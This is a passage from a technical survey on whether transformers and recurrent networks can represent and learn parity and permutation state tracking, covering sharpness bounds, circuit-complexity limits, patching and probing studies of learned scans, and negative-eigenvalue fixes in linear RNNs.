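3. In the second layer, the extra token looks for the mark with two heads. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

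The string 01101 has three 1s, so position 3 is marked. The answer is "odd" because 3 is an odd number, and the value of the bit at the marked position isn't used in this step.

The first step needs a uniform average, which softmax attention can compute and unique-hard attention cannot. The position vector at k already encodes whether k is odd, so the network only has to locate that position rather than compute k's parity.

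The construction was perfectly accurate on test strings of 1 to 1,000 bits, but its confidence approaches chance as strings get longer, as Hahn's theorem requires. For even n the final score is at most 2/n² in size, so at n = 1,000 the network gives the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.5000005. Layer normalisation can fix this. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by the square root of its variance plus a small constant ε. With ε = 0, it scales even a tiny score to a fixed size, and the loss can be made arbitrarily low. Real implementations use a positive ε, such as 0.00001, which limits each normalisation to magnifying a vector about 316 times, so confidence still falls on long strings.

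So softmax transformers can represent parity, and the early reading of Hahn's result was wrong for them. One weakness of the construction is that i/n changes with input length, so a longer string needs new position vectors. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence by adding a third layer, but every position in its version must attend to the whole string.

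*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer version that also works when positions attend only backwards, as in a language model. It uses softmax and no layer normalisation, yet the gap between its final outputs for odd and even strings stays above a fixed size on long strings. Hahn's bound allows this because its constant depends on the size of the position vectors, which here include the tenth power of the position. At position 1,000 that is 10³⁰, so a trained model is unlikely to learn this circuit.

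The same paper proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity at all input lengths, whatever the precision. The proof uses average sensitivity rather than the game between Alice and Bob that gave the limit for induction. That game gives no useful limit here, because Alice can send the parity of her bits in a single bit. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of fixed-degree polynomials. Such functions have an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of n.

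### Why training misses these solutions

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers from scratch with the same layers, heads and position vectors as their construction. None learned parity under any of the many settings they tried. To see why, they took the working weights and varied only the one that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss rose and fell so quickly around that value that gradient descent would have trouble finding it even from nearby. With a weight of 1.002, for example, a string with 500 ones would have its mark at position 501, and the network would give the wrong answer.

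*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that this defect affects every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function, not just one construction. The paper also points out that Hahn's 1/n bound can't explain why parity is hard to learn, because the bound applies equally to the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn well. Average sensitivity does distinguish the two functions.

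Their measure of fragility is sharpness, the average squared change in a network's output when a small random vector is added to its weights. With outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness would be 1 if the altered network returned 0 for every string and so kept no information about parity. The theorem covers networks whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers. However small the perturbation, sharpness on long enough strings is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length n, minus a term that is tiny in wide networks. This bound is close to 1 for parity but shrinks towards zero for majority, so the theorem predicts no problem for majority.

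The proof depends on how a transformer can magnify differences of order 1/n. The transformer needs either large weights or vectors with almost no variance, which layer normalisation then scales up by a large factor. For parity, the combined effect of the weights and layer normalisation has to grow roughly as the square root of n/log n. Randomly changing the weights makes near-zero variance very unlikely, so most of the magnification disappears. The altered network is then much less sensitive than parity, so it must disagree with parity on many strings.

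To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers with two heads and a width of 128 on four functions. They trained separate models for every string length from 4 to 30, with ten random starts each. They measured sharpness by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 0.050 |
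| Majority | about √n | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | none detectable |

Sharpness for parity rose about 28 times as fast as for majority, and was already close to 1 at around 30 bits. In networks trained on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly during training, and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

These networks learned parity, but this does not contradict the earlier failures. Each network handled only one length, and Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge. Staying correct at longer lengths is harder, because even the slightest deviation from the exact solution causes errors on long enough strings.

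In a further experiment, a transformer still computed parity but wrote out the running parity after each bit, and sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits. Each written step depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, so its sensitivity is small. This is good evidence that sensitivity within a single pass is what matters. However, the theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path training takes to it, and it was proved for encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string.

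### Work on curvature and generalisation in 2026

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, asked which functions have flat solutions. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over its own subset of the bits. Its degree D is the size of the largest subset, and its sparsity ω is the number of parities in the sum. They built a transformer for such functions and showed that its sharpness grows no faster than ωD³. They used this result to bound the error on new inputs, assuming that training finds a perfect fit that is at least as flat as their transformer and has weights at least as small.

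In their experiments, the gap between training and test error rose faster than linearly with degree, and they could not get models to converge above degree 5. The trained networks' overall weight norm and sharpness were both about a hundred times lower than the construction's. This supports the assumption, but it also shows that training settled on different weights. Those weights may or may not implement the same algorithm, so the construction can't be assumed to be the learned mechanism. Because the result is an upper bound on error, it can guarantee that simple functions generalise but can't prove that complicated ones fail to.

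A steep solution may also be hard to approach. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, simpler models that combine inputs through a tree of multiplications. These networks can represent parity, and the team proved that they have no bad local minima among weights of minimum norm. Training can still stall at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest. Near one such point for parity on n bits, moving a small distance d can lower the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits, halving the distance divides this bound by about 131,000. Nobody has shown that transformers have the same saddle. If they do, training has to cross a plateau before it reaches the steep solution that Hahn and Rofin describe.

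Furman and colleagues also recall an older result that no method in a broad class that includes standard gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. This difficulty differs from that of learning the parity of all the bits, because the learner must also discover which bits matter.

### Inside networks that learn parity

Lintilhac and Shaikh examined a network of about 1,000 weights that had learned a sum of three parities. Some rows of its attention matrix picked out exactly the bits of one parity, such as bits 9, 14 and 17. Its feed-forward stage computed a curve that rose and fell in cycles, as it must to tell odd counts from even ones. This is close to their construction, which averages the relevant bits and then classifies each possible average as coming from an odd or even count. But they stress that such close matches are rare and that trained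 networks often look different.

A different training method led to another mechanism in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), where a simplified four-layer transformer learned the parity of 16 out of 30 bits. Training began with the intermediate steps written out, as parities of pairs, then of groups of four, and so on. Each later stage replaced half of the remaining steps with blanks. The loss jumped at every change and then recovered, and the final network was 100% accurate with no written steps. In each layer, a position attended mainly to two others, which held the two smaller parities it had to combine. The calculation was therefore a binary tree, with one level per layer.

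Theory suggests even less depth can be enough for this kind of problem. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then give the answer in a single step. This model uses linear attention instead of softmax, so the one-layer limit doesn't apply to it.

The tree and the counting construction both compute parity, but a tree that combines groups in pairs at each layer can cover only 16 bits in four layers, while the counting construction handles any length in two. The theorem on sharpness and the proofs about expressive power are not enough to predict which one this network would learn. It probably learned the tree because the written steps were the partial parities that the tree needs.

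A limit on learning is therefore weaker evidence about mechanisms than a limit on representation. No training method can produce a one-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at all lengths, whereas Hahn and Rofin's theorem, a limit on learning, does not rule out any mechanism. It implies that solutions for long strings occupy a very small part of weight space, so ordinary training should rarely find them, but training on a different sequence of tasks may find one. Some transformers learn a related quantity, the parity of a permutation, as a shortcut for tracking shuffled objects.

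The theorem is more useful as a check on a network that seems to compute parity in one pass. On long strings, small random changes to its weights should ruin its accuracy. If they don't, the network is probably computing something less sensitive that happens to agree with parity on the test strings. To tell a tree from a counting network, a researcher could change two 0s to 1s within one group of bits. The group's parity stays the same, so in a tree the activation that stores it should barely change. In a counting network, the first-layer average should change by 2/n.

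## Tracking a shuffled order: which algorithm transformers learn

Parity is the simplest case of state tracking, which means working out the current state of a system from a sequence of updates. Shuffling objects is a richer case because the order of the updates matters, which it never does for parity. If three objects start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

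Mathematicians call a reshuffling a permutation, and permutation composition is another name for the word problem from the first section. S3 is the set of the six permutations of three objects, and S5 is the set of the 120 permutations of five. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce and even otherwise. The parity of a whole list depends only on how many of its permutations are odd.

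Composition is also associative, so you can combine the third and fourth permutations before you know the result of the first two. The pairwise method described earlier, which theorists call an associative scan, relies on this property and needs seven rounds for 100 permutations.

### Why five objects are harder than three

For three objects, there is a faster method than the scan. Changing ABC to BCA is a rotation by one place. Every permutation in S3 is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes followed by a swap of the first two objects. A swap reverses the direction of every rotation after it, so two counts give the answer. The first finds whether the number of swaps before each position is odd or even, which determines the direction of that position's rotation. The second adds the rotations, counting one direction as positive and the other as negative, and takes the remainder after division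 by 3.

In the example above, the first permutation is a swap with no rotation. The second, which exchanges the last two objects, is a rotation by two places followed by a swap. One swap comes before that rotation, so it counts as −2, which leaves a remainder of 1. The two swaps cancel, and the result is a rotation by one place, from ABC to BCA, as before. Majority gates can do both counts in constant depth, so S3 is in TC0, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*.

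No such method is known for five objects, and Barrington's theorem explains why one would be surprising. The UMass lecture notes *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* give a short proof that builds logic gates out of permutations. Suppose one list of permutations has the combined effect p when a bit x is 1 and no effect when x is 0, and a second list does the same with q and a bit y. Suppose we run the first list, then the second, then the first in reverse to undo it, then the second in reverse. Everything cancels if either bit is 0, and the result is p, q, undo p, undo q if both are 1.

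Suppose p sends position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while q follows the cycle 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. The result is the cycle 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. The combined list is an AND gate, and its output can feed into another gate because it also moves all five objects. Adding one fixed permutation at the end makes a NOT gate. Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of at most about n² permutations. Anything that solves S5 can therefore solve every problem in NC1.

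With three objects, the same trick works for only one level of gates. Doing and undoing two permutations in S3 always leaves a rotation, and the order in which rotations of three objects are applied doesn't matter, so at the next level everything cancels. A group of permutations is called solvable if everything cancels in this way after some number of levels. S3 and S4 are solvable, but S5 is not.

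### Constructions with few layers

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) used these facts to construct transformers that can track any system with a finite number of states, such as a shuffled row of objects. Instead of storing the current state and updating it once per input, as a recurrent network would, their transformer stores what a stretch of inputs would do to every possible state. Each layer combines these effects for neighbouring stretches. This is an associative scan, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The width depends on the number of states, not the input length.

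For solvable systems they needed even less depth. By a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, every such system can be split into counters and simple memory cells. One layer can simulate each of these, so the number of layers doesn't depend on the input length. The one-layer limit on parity still holds, because the feed-forward stage in these counters gets wider as the input gets longer. Liu and colleagues also proved that the limit on the five-object problem, which assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, applies to every system that is not solvable. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also builds networks for composite systems one component at a time, and makes finer distinctions between systems.

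Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best of 20 runs was over 99% accurate for every system with finitely many states, including S5. Training was unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences. These networks were too shallow to apply one input per layer, so they must have found shortcuts of some kind, but Liu and colleagues did not claim that these were the shortcuts in their proofs.

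### Four candidates and their signatures

Li and colleagues set out to identify the algorithm. They described four candidates and worked out what patching and probing should show for each.

- The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers, as the two counts do for S3.
- The associative algorithm is the scan. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations.
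- The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of every state in a few layers, which rules out half of the possible states. It then uses a scan to find whatever else is needed to identify the state.

For the patching test, the team changed only the first permutation in a list. They ran the model on the changed list and, at one layer, restored the original activations at every position from the start to a chosen cutoff. If the output returned to the original answer, the restored positions contained information about the first permutation that the final position still needed.

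In a scan over 64 permutations, that information reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 32 after five. The restored stretch must therefore double in length with each layer to have any effect. In the sequential algorithm, the required length grows by one position per layer.

The team also trained linear probes to read the current state, or only its parity, at each layer.

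| Algorithm | Layers for 100 permutations | Patching: stretch to restore | Probing: positions with a readable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | About 100 | One position longer per layer | 5% after layer 5, 7% after layer 7 |
| Parallel | A fixed number | Any stretch works up to a fixed layer, and none after it | All positions from a fixed layer |
| Associative | 7 | Doubles with each layer | 32% after layer 5, all after layer 7 |
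| Parity-associative | About 7, plus a few for parity | Doubles, but after the parity layers it restores only about half of the effect | As for associative, with parity readable everywhere from an early layer |

The number of layers rules out the sequential algorithm before any experiment. Pythia-160M, the model Li and colleagues used most, has 12 layers. If it applied one permutation per layer, it could track only about 12, so if it is correct on sequences of 100, it must be using a different algorithm.

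A model could apply several permutations per layer, but to cover 100 permutations in 12 layers, it would need to apply nine at a time. Liu and colleagues note that, unless such a layer exploits the structure of the problem, its width must grow exponentially with the number of steps it takes at once. Nine permutations from S5 have about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations. Even nine from S3 have about ten million, far more than the width of any layer in these models. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Sequential Group Composition*, showing that two-layer networks need exponential width to learn the task perfectly.

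This exclusion follows from simple arithmetic, without assuming that TC0 differs from NC1. The circuit-class limit relies on that assumption and doesn't apply at a length of 100, so it can't rule out the parallel algorithm for S5 here.

### What the trained models did

Li and colleagues generated one million different lists of 100 permutations from S3 and from S5, and set aside a tenth for analysis. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes to give the state after every permutation in a single pass. Some models started from weights trained on ordinary text and others from random weights.

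The trained models fell into two groups. In one, the stretch that had to be restored doubled with each layer, as expected for the associative algorithm. The other group matched the parity-associative algorithm. The probing and patching results agreed in every case. No model showed evidence of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one, even for S3.

Attention patterns supported the same division. In a parity-associative model trained on S3, one early head gave clearly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the lengths tested. No head in the associative model did so at more than about 3% of lengths. A network needs a head that picks out odd permutations in order to count them. In the associative models, strong attention links formed a tree that reached further back at each layer, though with redundant and crossing branches.

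The two groups also differed in how their accuracy fell on long lists. Li and colleagues recorded the list length at which accuracy first dropped below 98%. In the associative models, this length was the same for the parity and the full state. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer lists than the full state did. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists than the parity-associative models, and they also learned faster.

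The patching results are good causal evidence about where information travels, and they rule out the other two candidates for these models. But Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. Any method that gathers information over stretches that double in length would produce much the same pattern, whatever it stored about each stretch. The description of the parity-associative algorithm is especially loose because it doesn't specify how a model combines the information other than parity. That information also took different forms in different runs. In S3 models, the six states sat at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even states on one face and the odd states on the opposite face, but the pairing between odd and even states varied.

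Theory had supplied the associative algorithm and ruled out the sequential one, but it gave no reason to expect that models would not learn the constant-depth method for S3. The parity-associative models carried out the first of that method's two counts, then used a scan where a second count would have been enough. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so a researcher who tested only published algorithms would have found that about half of the GPT-2 models matched none of them.

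These models learned parity over 100 steps, while the transformers in the last section struggled with strings of 50 bits or fewer. The training labels probably explain much of the difference. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on parity. Given only the final answer, it did not learn strings of 20 bits with any amount of data they tried, but 644 examples were enough when they labelled every position with the parity so far. Li and colleagues also labelled every position, so their models could learn short lists first and extend from there.

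### What switches the mechanism

The order of the training data alone could decide which mechanism a model learned. Architecture and starting weights also affected which one it was likely to learn, but model size made little difference. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while randomly initialized ones tended to learn the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models learned each algorithm about equally often, whether or not they were pretrained.

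Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned by adding a stage of training. In one experiment, models with random starting weights first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents made of S3 permutations. Each document favoured certain permutations, much as a text on one topic favours certain words. When then trained on the tracking task, these models always learned the associative algorithm. The extra stage had no effect when the permutations in the documents were uniformly random, so next-token training alone was not the cause.

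Training first on parity instead led models to the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Training on short lists before long ones made no clear difference to which algorithm models learned. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. All five were perfect on lists of 25, but only the two associative models generalised to lists of 50 before training on them.

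Models with the same architecture learned two different mechanisms for the same task, so no result about expressive power could have predicted which one a given model would learn.

Constructions can also mislead about how much depth a mechanism needs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out that the scan by Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length. Their own version repeats one block of layers and uses the same weights at every length. By their figures, 32 layers are enough for 107 inputs and 80 layers for about 440,000, or four more layers each time the length doubles. At that rate, a 12-layer model would handle only three inputs, yet trained models of that depth handled 100, though they only had to work up to the lengths they had seen. The theory's growth rate did carry over to trained models. In Merrill and Sabharwal's training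 experiments, the depth that models needed also grew with the logarithm of the length.

### When the layers run out

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that a transformer with too few layers for a full scan still does better than guessing beyond a certain length. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 100 permutations and similar operations. The models' answers were exact for a short opening stretch of each list. Beyond it, the models still identified the class of states that contained the answer, but chose almost at random within that class.

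For S3 and S5, the class was the permutation's parity. Three states share each parity in S3, so an S3 model was right about a third of the time. In S5, 60 states share each parity, and an S5 model was right about one time in 60. The even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, but their 12 states fall into three classes of four. One model picked the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time. The even permutations of five objects have no such classes, and accuracy stayed at chance.

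Zhang and Li proved that these classes contain exactly the information that survives when the order of the inputs is lost. Shuffling the earlier inputs also barely changed the models' predictions beyond the exact stretch. So the networks seem to have combined operations in order for as far as they could, and otherwise counted them. This fits the parity-associative models, whose parity predictions stayed accurate for longer than their state predictions, and suggests that parity was one case of a more general pattern. A few models, however, retained some information about order. One trained on S4 tracked six classes of four states each, almost perfectly up to position 20.

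Much longer training hardly increased the number of permutations that models tracked exactly. After five million updates, an S4 model was reliable for only the first nine. Zhang and Li found that each example still pushed the weights towards telling the members of a class apart, but the pushes from different examples nearly cancelled. It is unclear whether this cancellation stops the learning, because changing the updates to counter it did not help models track more permutations exactly.

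Their work also offers a new way to tell a scan from step-by-step tracking. Suppose a network stores only object A's position. It can update this position one step at a time, since the next permutation determines where A goes from there. But it can't find the position by combining the same record for two separate stretches. If the first stretch moves A from position 1 to position 3, the network needs a record of where the second stretch sends an object at position 3, not position 1. Parity can be computed either step by step or by combining stretches.

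Recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, passed through stages in which they had partial knowledge of the first kind. While learning the even permutations of five objects, they could locate two of the objects but not the other three. Copying a few components of the internal state from one run to another transferred those two locations, and the predictions stayed consistent with them over the next 50 inputs. Zhang and Li found no such stage in the standard transformers they surveyed. This is what we would expect if transformers use a scan, and the test doesn't require a guess about what each layer does. Zhang and Li describe this difference as an observation, not a proof that transformers can't learn such partial knowledge.

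Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that a transformer learns one scan for all lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data needed to train one model on many lengths with the total needed to train a separate model for each length. If the single model learned a mechanism that works for all lengths, it should need much less data. Recurrent networks showed this saving when the training format suited them. Transformers showed little or no saving, and when they wrote out intermediate steps, the single model needed about three and a half times as much data as the separate models combined. Most of these tests used addition modulo 5 on at most ten numbers, so the results may not fully apply to 100 permutations. But Li and colleagues suspected something similar because the attention patterns they observed looked like several trees laid over one another.

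Repeating layers helps a transformer with longer inputs, but it doesn't seem to make the model process operations one at a time. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), models that reused their layers tracked states on longer sequences than they had trained on, while making an ordinary transformer larger brought no comparable gain. The number of repetitions these models needed did not match the number of operations. On much longer sequences, their accuracy also fell to near chance.

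### State tracking in ordinary text

Language models rarely get a label for every intermediate state. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) expressed permutation composition in a more natural format, as programs that rearrange variables and occasionally print them. They trained models on these programs with ordinary next-token prediction. Transformers failed, while suitable recurrent networks succeeded. The clean scans that Li and colleagues found may therefore depend on having a label for every state.

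*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models trained on ordinary text, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts described the contents of seven boxes, then a series of operations that added, removed or moved objects, and ended with a question about what one box contained. At the last word of the prompt, probes could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box, but probes for each object's location were right less than 30% of the time. The box's earlier contents did not become readable at earlier layers than its final contents, which suggests that the models did not apply the operations one after another. They seemed to collect the relevant facts in parallel once the prompt had specified the box.

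Tang and colleagues contrast this with the layer-by-layer composition in Li and colleagues' models, and suggest that it arises because the text names each object it moves. Tang and colleagues' task is also theoretically easier, because each object's location depends only on the last operation that mentions it. A model can look up that operation without composing any others, so neither the limit for S5 nor the reasons for expecting a scan apply.

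The lookup had a flaw that a test of ordinary accuracy would have missed. When an instruction removed an object from one box, the models marked that object as gone, whichever box it was in. Tang and colleagues predicted that an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 would make a model omit the hat in Box 3. This happened in 84% of cases for CodeLlama and 49% for Llama. When the team erased the mark in the failed cases, the models included the hat again about 60% of the time.

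Swaps described in words are closer to S5, because the effect of a swap depends on where earlier swaps left the objects. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the model gemma-4-26b had to answer without writing out any steps. Its accuracy was 100% after one swap, 88% to 94% after two, and 40% to 75% after three or four. It could still repeat the last swap correctly every time, so it still had access to the text. Models that write out their reasoning can track many more swaps, though not reliably. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), three of ten models solved all five documents of 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

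A scan over four swaps takes only two rounds, so a lack of layers can't explain the drop after two swaps. The model may combine swaps inaccurately, or it may use a lookup like the one for boxes, which works only while the swaps don't affect one another. Patching could distinguish these explanations. If the model combines swaps, changing an early one should alter an intermediate result that represents several swaps at once, whereas a lookup would have no such result.

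## State tracking in recurrent networks: a limit that depended on exact arithmetic

A recurrent network seems better suited than a transformer to following shuffled objects, because it can apply each reshuffling to the current order as it reads, without combining reshufflings with one another. Older designs such as the LSTM, which apply a non-linear function at every step, can do this. With one layer and enough numbers in the state, they can track any system with finitely many states.

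That non-linear function also makes them slow to train, because a computer can't start on step 500 until it has finished step 499. Linear recurrent networks leave it out. Their update is

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t,

where h_t is the state after token t. In most recent designs the network computes the matrix A_t and the vector b_t from the token. Two updates in a row make a single update of the same form:

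A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can therefore process a long text with an associative scan. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba have this form. They appeared to combine the parallel training of a transformer with the running state of an LSTM.

### What the circuit argument covers

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the common versions are no better off than transformers. Their proof writes the recurrence out as a sum. After three tokens, starting from a state of zero, the state is

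h₃ = A₃A₂b₁ + A₃b₂ + b₃.

Majority gates can do the addition, as they do for attention, so the hard part is computing the matrix products. TC0 circuits can do this in three cases.

- A is the same at every step, as in S4. Each product is then a power of one matrix.
- A_t changes with the token but is diagonal, as in Mamba, so each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier. The matrix product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers.
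- A_t equals W D_t W⁻¹, where W is fixed and D_t is diagonal. Each W⁻¹ cancels the W that follows it, which leaves the diagonal case.

If TC0 differs from NC1, no log-precision network of these kinds with a fixed number of layers solves the S5 problem at every input length. The argument does not cover matrices that change with the token and cannot all be diagonalized in the same basis. Five-by-five permutation matrices are an example, and multiplying a list of them is the S5 problem.

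The proof applies to the written-out sum. A real network that updates its state step by step rounds at every step, which can give a slightly different answer. Merrill and colleagues assume in a footnote that the difference is negligible.

They also trained networks on three 60-element groups: the even permutations of five objects (A5), a solvable group in which the order of multiplication still matters, and addition modulo 60. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy. On the first two groups, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer, as did a linear one whose matrices could depend on the token without restriction.

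The limit predicts the extra depth needed on A5, but this is weak evidence that the limit is the cause, because the same models also needed extra layers for the solvable group, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether these architectures can't represent a constant-depth solution for that group or merely fail to learn one. Ebrahimi and colleagues later found that Mamba learns largely separate solutions to S5 for different sequence lengths, though to a lesser extent than transformers do.

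The one-layer linear network is more informative because its recurrence is still linear, but its matrices are unrestricted and it does not fail. Unrestricted matrices take too much compute to train at scale, so designers looked for a kind that needs less compute and can still track state.

### Why parity needs a negative factor

Mamba also fails at parity, because its multipliers are never negative. The circuit argument doesn't explain this failure, since parity is in TC0. A recurrent network can compute parity by storing one number, which starts at 1, and multiplying it by −1 for every 1 in the input and by 1 for every 0. On the string 1011 the state runs −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means "odd". Mamba computes its multipliers as exponentials of negative numbers, so they always lie between 0 and 1 and can't flip the state's sign.

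Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this observation from diagonal matrices to all linear recurrent networks. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix scales some vector. For a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the multipliers on the diagonal. They proved that a network with a fixed number of bits can compute parity at every length only if some layer has a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue.

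An input of all 1s shows why. With a multiplier of 0.5 and an addition of 1 at each step, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. The changes soon become too small for the available bits to represent, so the state stops changing while the correct answer keeps alternating. The next layer then receives a constant input, and its state eventually stops changing too. A multiplier of exactly 1 avoids this because the state can then count the 1s, but the count eventually outgrows any fixed number of bits.

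Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting in threes requires a complex eigenvalue, which corresponds to a rotation. A negative eigenvalue is not enough, because a sign can only alternate between two values. Neither result assumes that TC0 differs from NC1, but both assume that the network computes matrix products exactly and rounds only afterwards. The team adopted this assumption from Merrill and colleagues to keep the proof manageable.

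To fix the failure on parity, the team extended the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation. They then trained the models on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's best score rose from 0.000 to 1.000, and the score of DeltaNet, a design with non-diagonal matrices, rose from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022. The restricted eigenvalue range was the obstacle here, as the limit implied, and removing the restriction was enough for training to succeed.

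### Reflections that swap two objects

DeltaNet and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, can also handle order. Their state is a matrix, but every column follows the same rule, so one column s is enough to show how it works:

s_t = α(s_{t−1} − β(k·s_{t−1})k) + βvk.

The network computes all the other quantities from the current token. The key k is a unit vector that marks a direction in the state, v is the value to store there, β is the write strength, and α is a gate that lets the state fade. DeltaNet has no gate, which amounts to α = 1. When α and β are both 1, the update replaces whatever the state held along k with v.

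If the state is (5, 8), the key k is (1/√2, −1/√2), v = 0 and α = 1, the new state is (5 + 1.5β, 8 − 1.5β). With a write strength of β = 1, it is (6.5, 6.5), and the order of the two numbers is lost. With β = 2, it is (8, 5), which swaps the numbers by reflecting the state in the line perpendicular to k. The update matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β, so the swap requires an eigenvalue of −1. The original designs kept β between 0 and 1, so their eigenvalues were never negative and this update could not make the swap.

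With five coordinates, the same kind of key can swap any two of five objects. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet on S5 sequences that consisted only of swaps. One layer learned the task fully with the wider range, while five layers with the original range generalized only slightly past the training length of 32.

A single token can also stand for a more complicated permutation, such as moving five objects around a cycle, which takes four swaps. DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token, so Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, let the network make several. By the swap construction, n reflections are enough for any permutation that moves up to n + 1 objects. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on up to 512. The networks needed two reflections per token for S3 and four for S5, as the construction suggests. But they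 needed only two for S4, where the construction uses three, and two for A5, where it uses four.

The 24 permutations in S4 combine like the rotations of a cube, and those in A5 combine like the rotations of a dodecahedron. Two reflections make a rotation, so two are enough to represent each permutation. To see whether a trained S4 network worked this way, the team recorded its write strengths for all 24 permutations. In one head, both write strengths were close to 2 every time, and three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the head's keys.

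The write strengths are better evidence than the three directions, since the keys for swapping four objects also span three dimensions. A network built on swaps would need one reflection for a single swap and three for a cycle of four, but this head used two for every permutation. Nobody intervened on the head to confirm that the answers depended on it. Still, a researcher who assumed that the swap construction used the fewest possible reflections would have predicted failure, and then looked for the wrong mechanism.

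Proof that a solution exists was again a poor guide to what networks learn in training. The same paper proves that two DeltaNet layers with one reflection per token can track S3, but trained two-layer networks did poorly, and good performance required three layers.

Other designs have since used reflections too. Mamba-3's complex-valued updates can rotate the state but don't capture the order of operations. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection that depends on the token. With this addition, a single block tracked swaps in S5 and a simulated shell game, on which standard Mamba-3 still made errors.

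Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) put the non-linear function back in *M²RNN*, citing the circuit limit as their motivation. They argue that older non-linear networks did badly at language mainly because their states were small. Their design has a much larger state, and it tracked S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those it was trained on. However, their summary of the theory wrongly lists Gated DeltaNet among networks whose matrices are diagonal or independent of the input. Gated DeltaNet's matrices are neither, so the proof by Merrill and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

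### Four levels of state tracking

Parity is much easier than S5, and much of what programs do with variables is easier still. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, each including the ones before it.

- **Write-once** (r-trivial): `let x = 4`, with no later change to x. Once the state has changed, no update can bring an earlier state back.
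- **Overwriting** (aperiodic): `x = 4`, and later `x = 2`. Repeating an update eventually stops having any effect.
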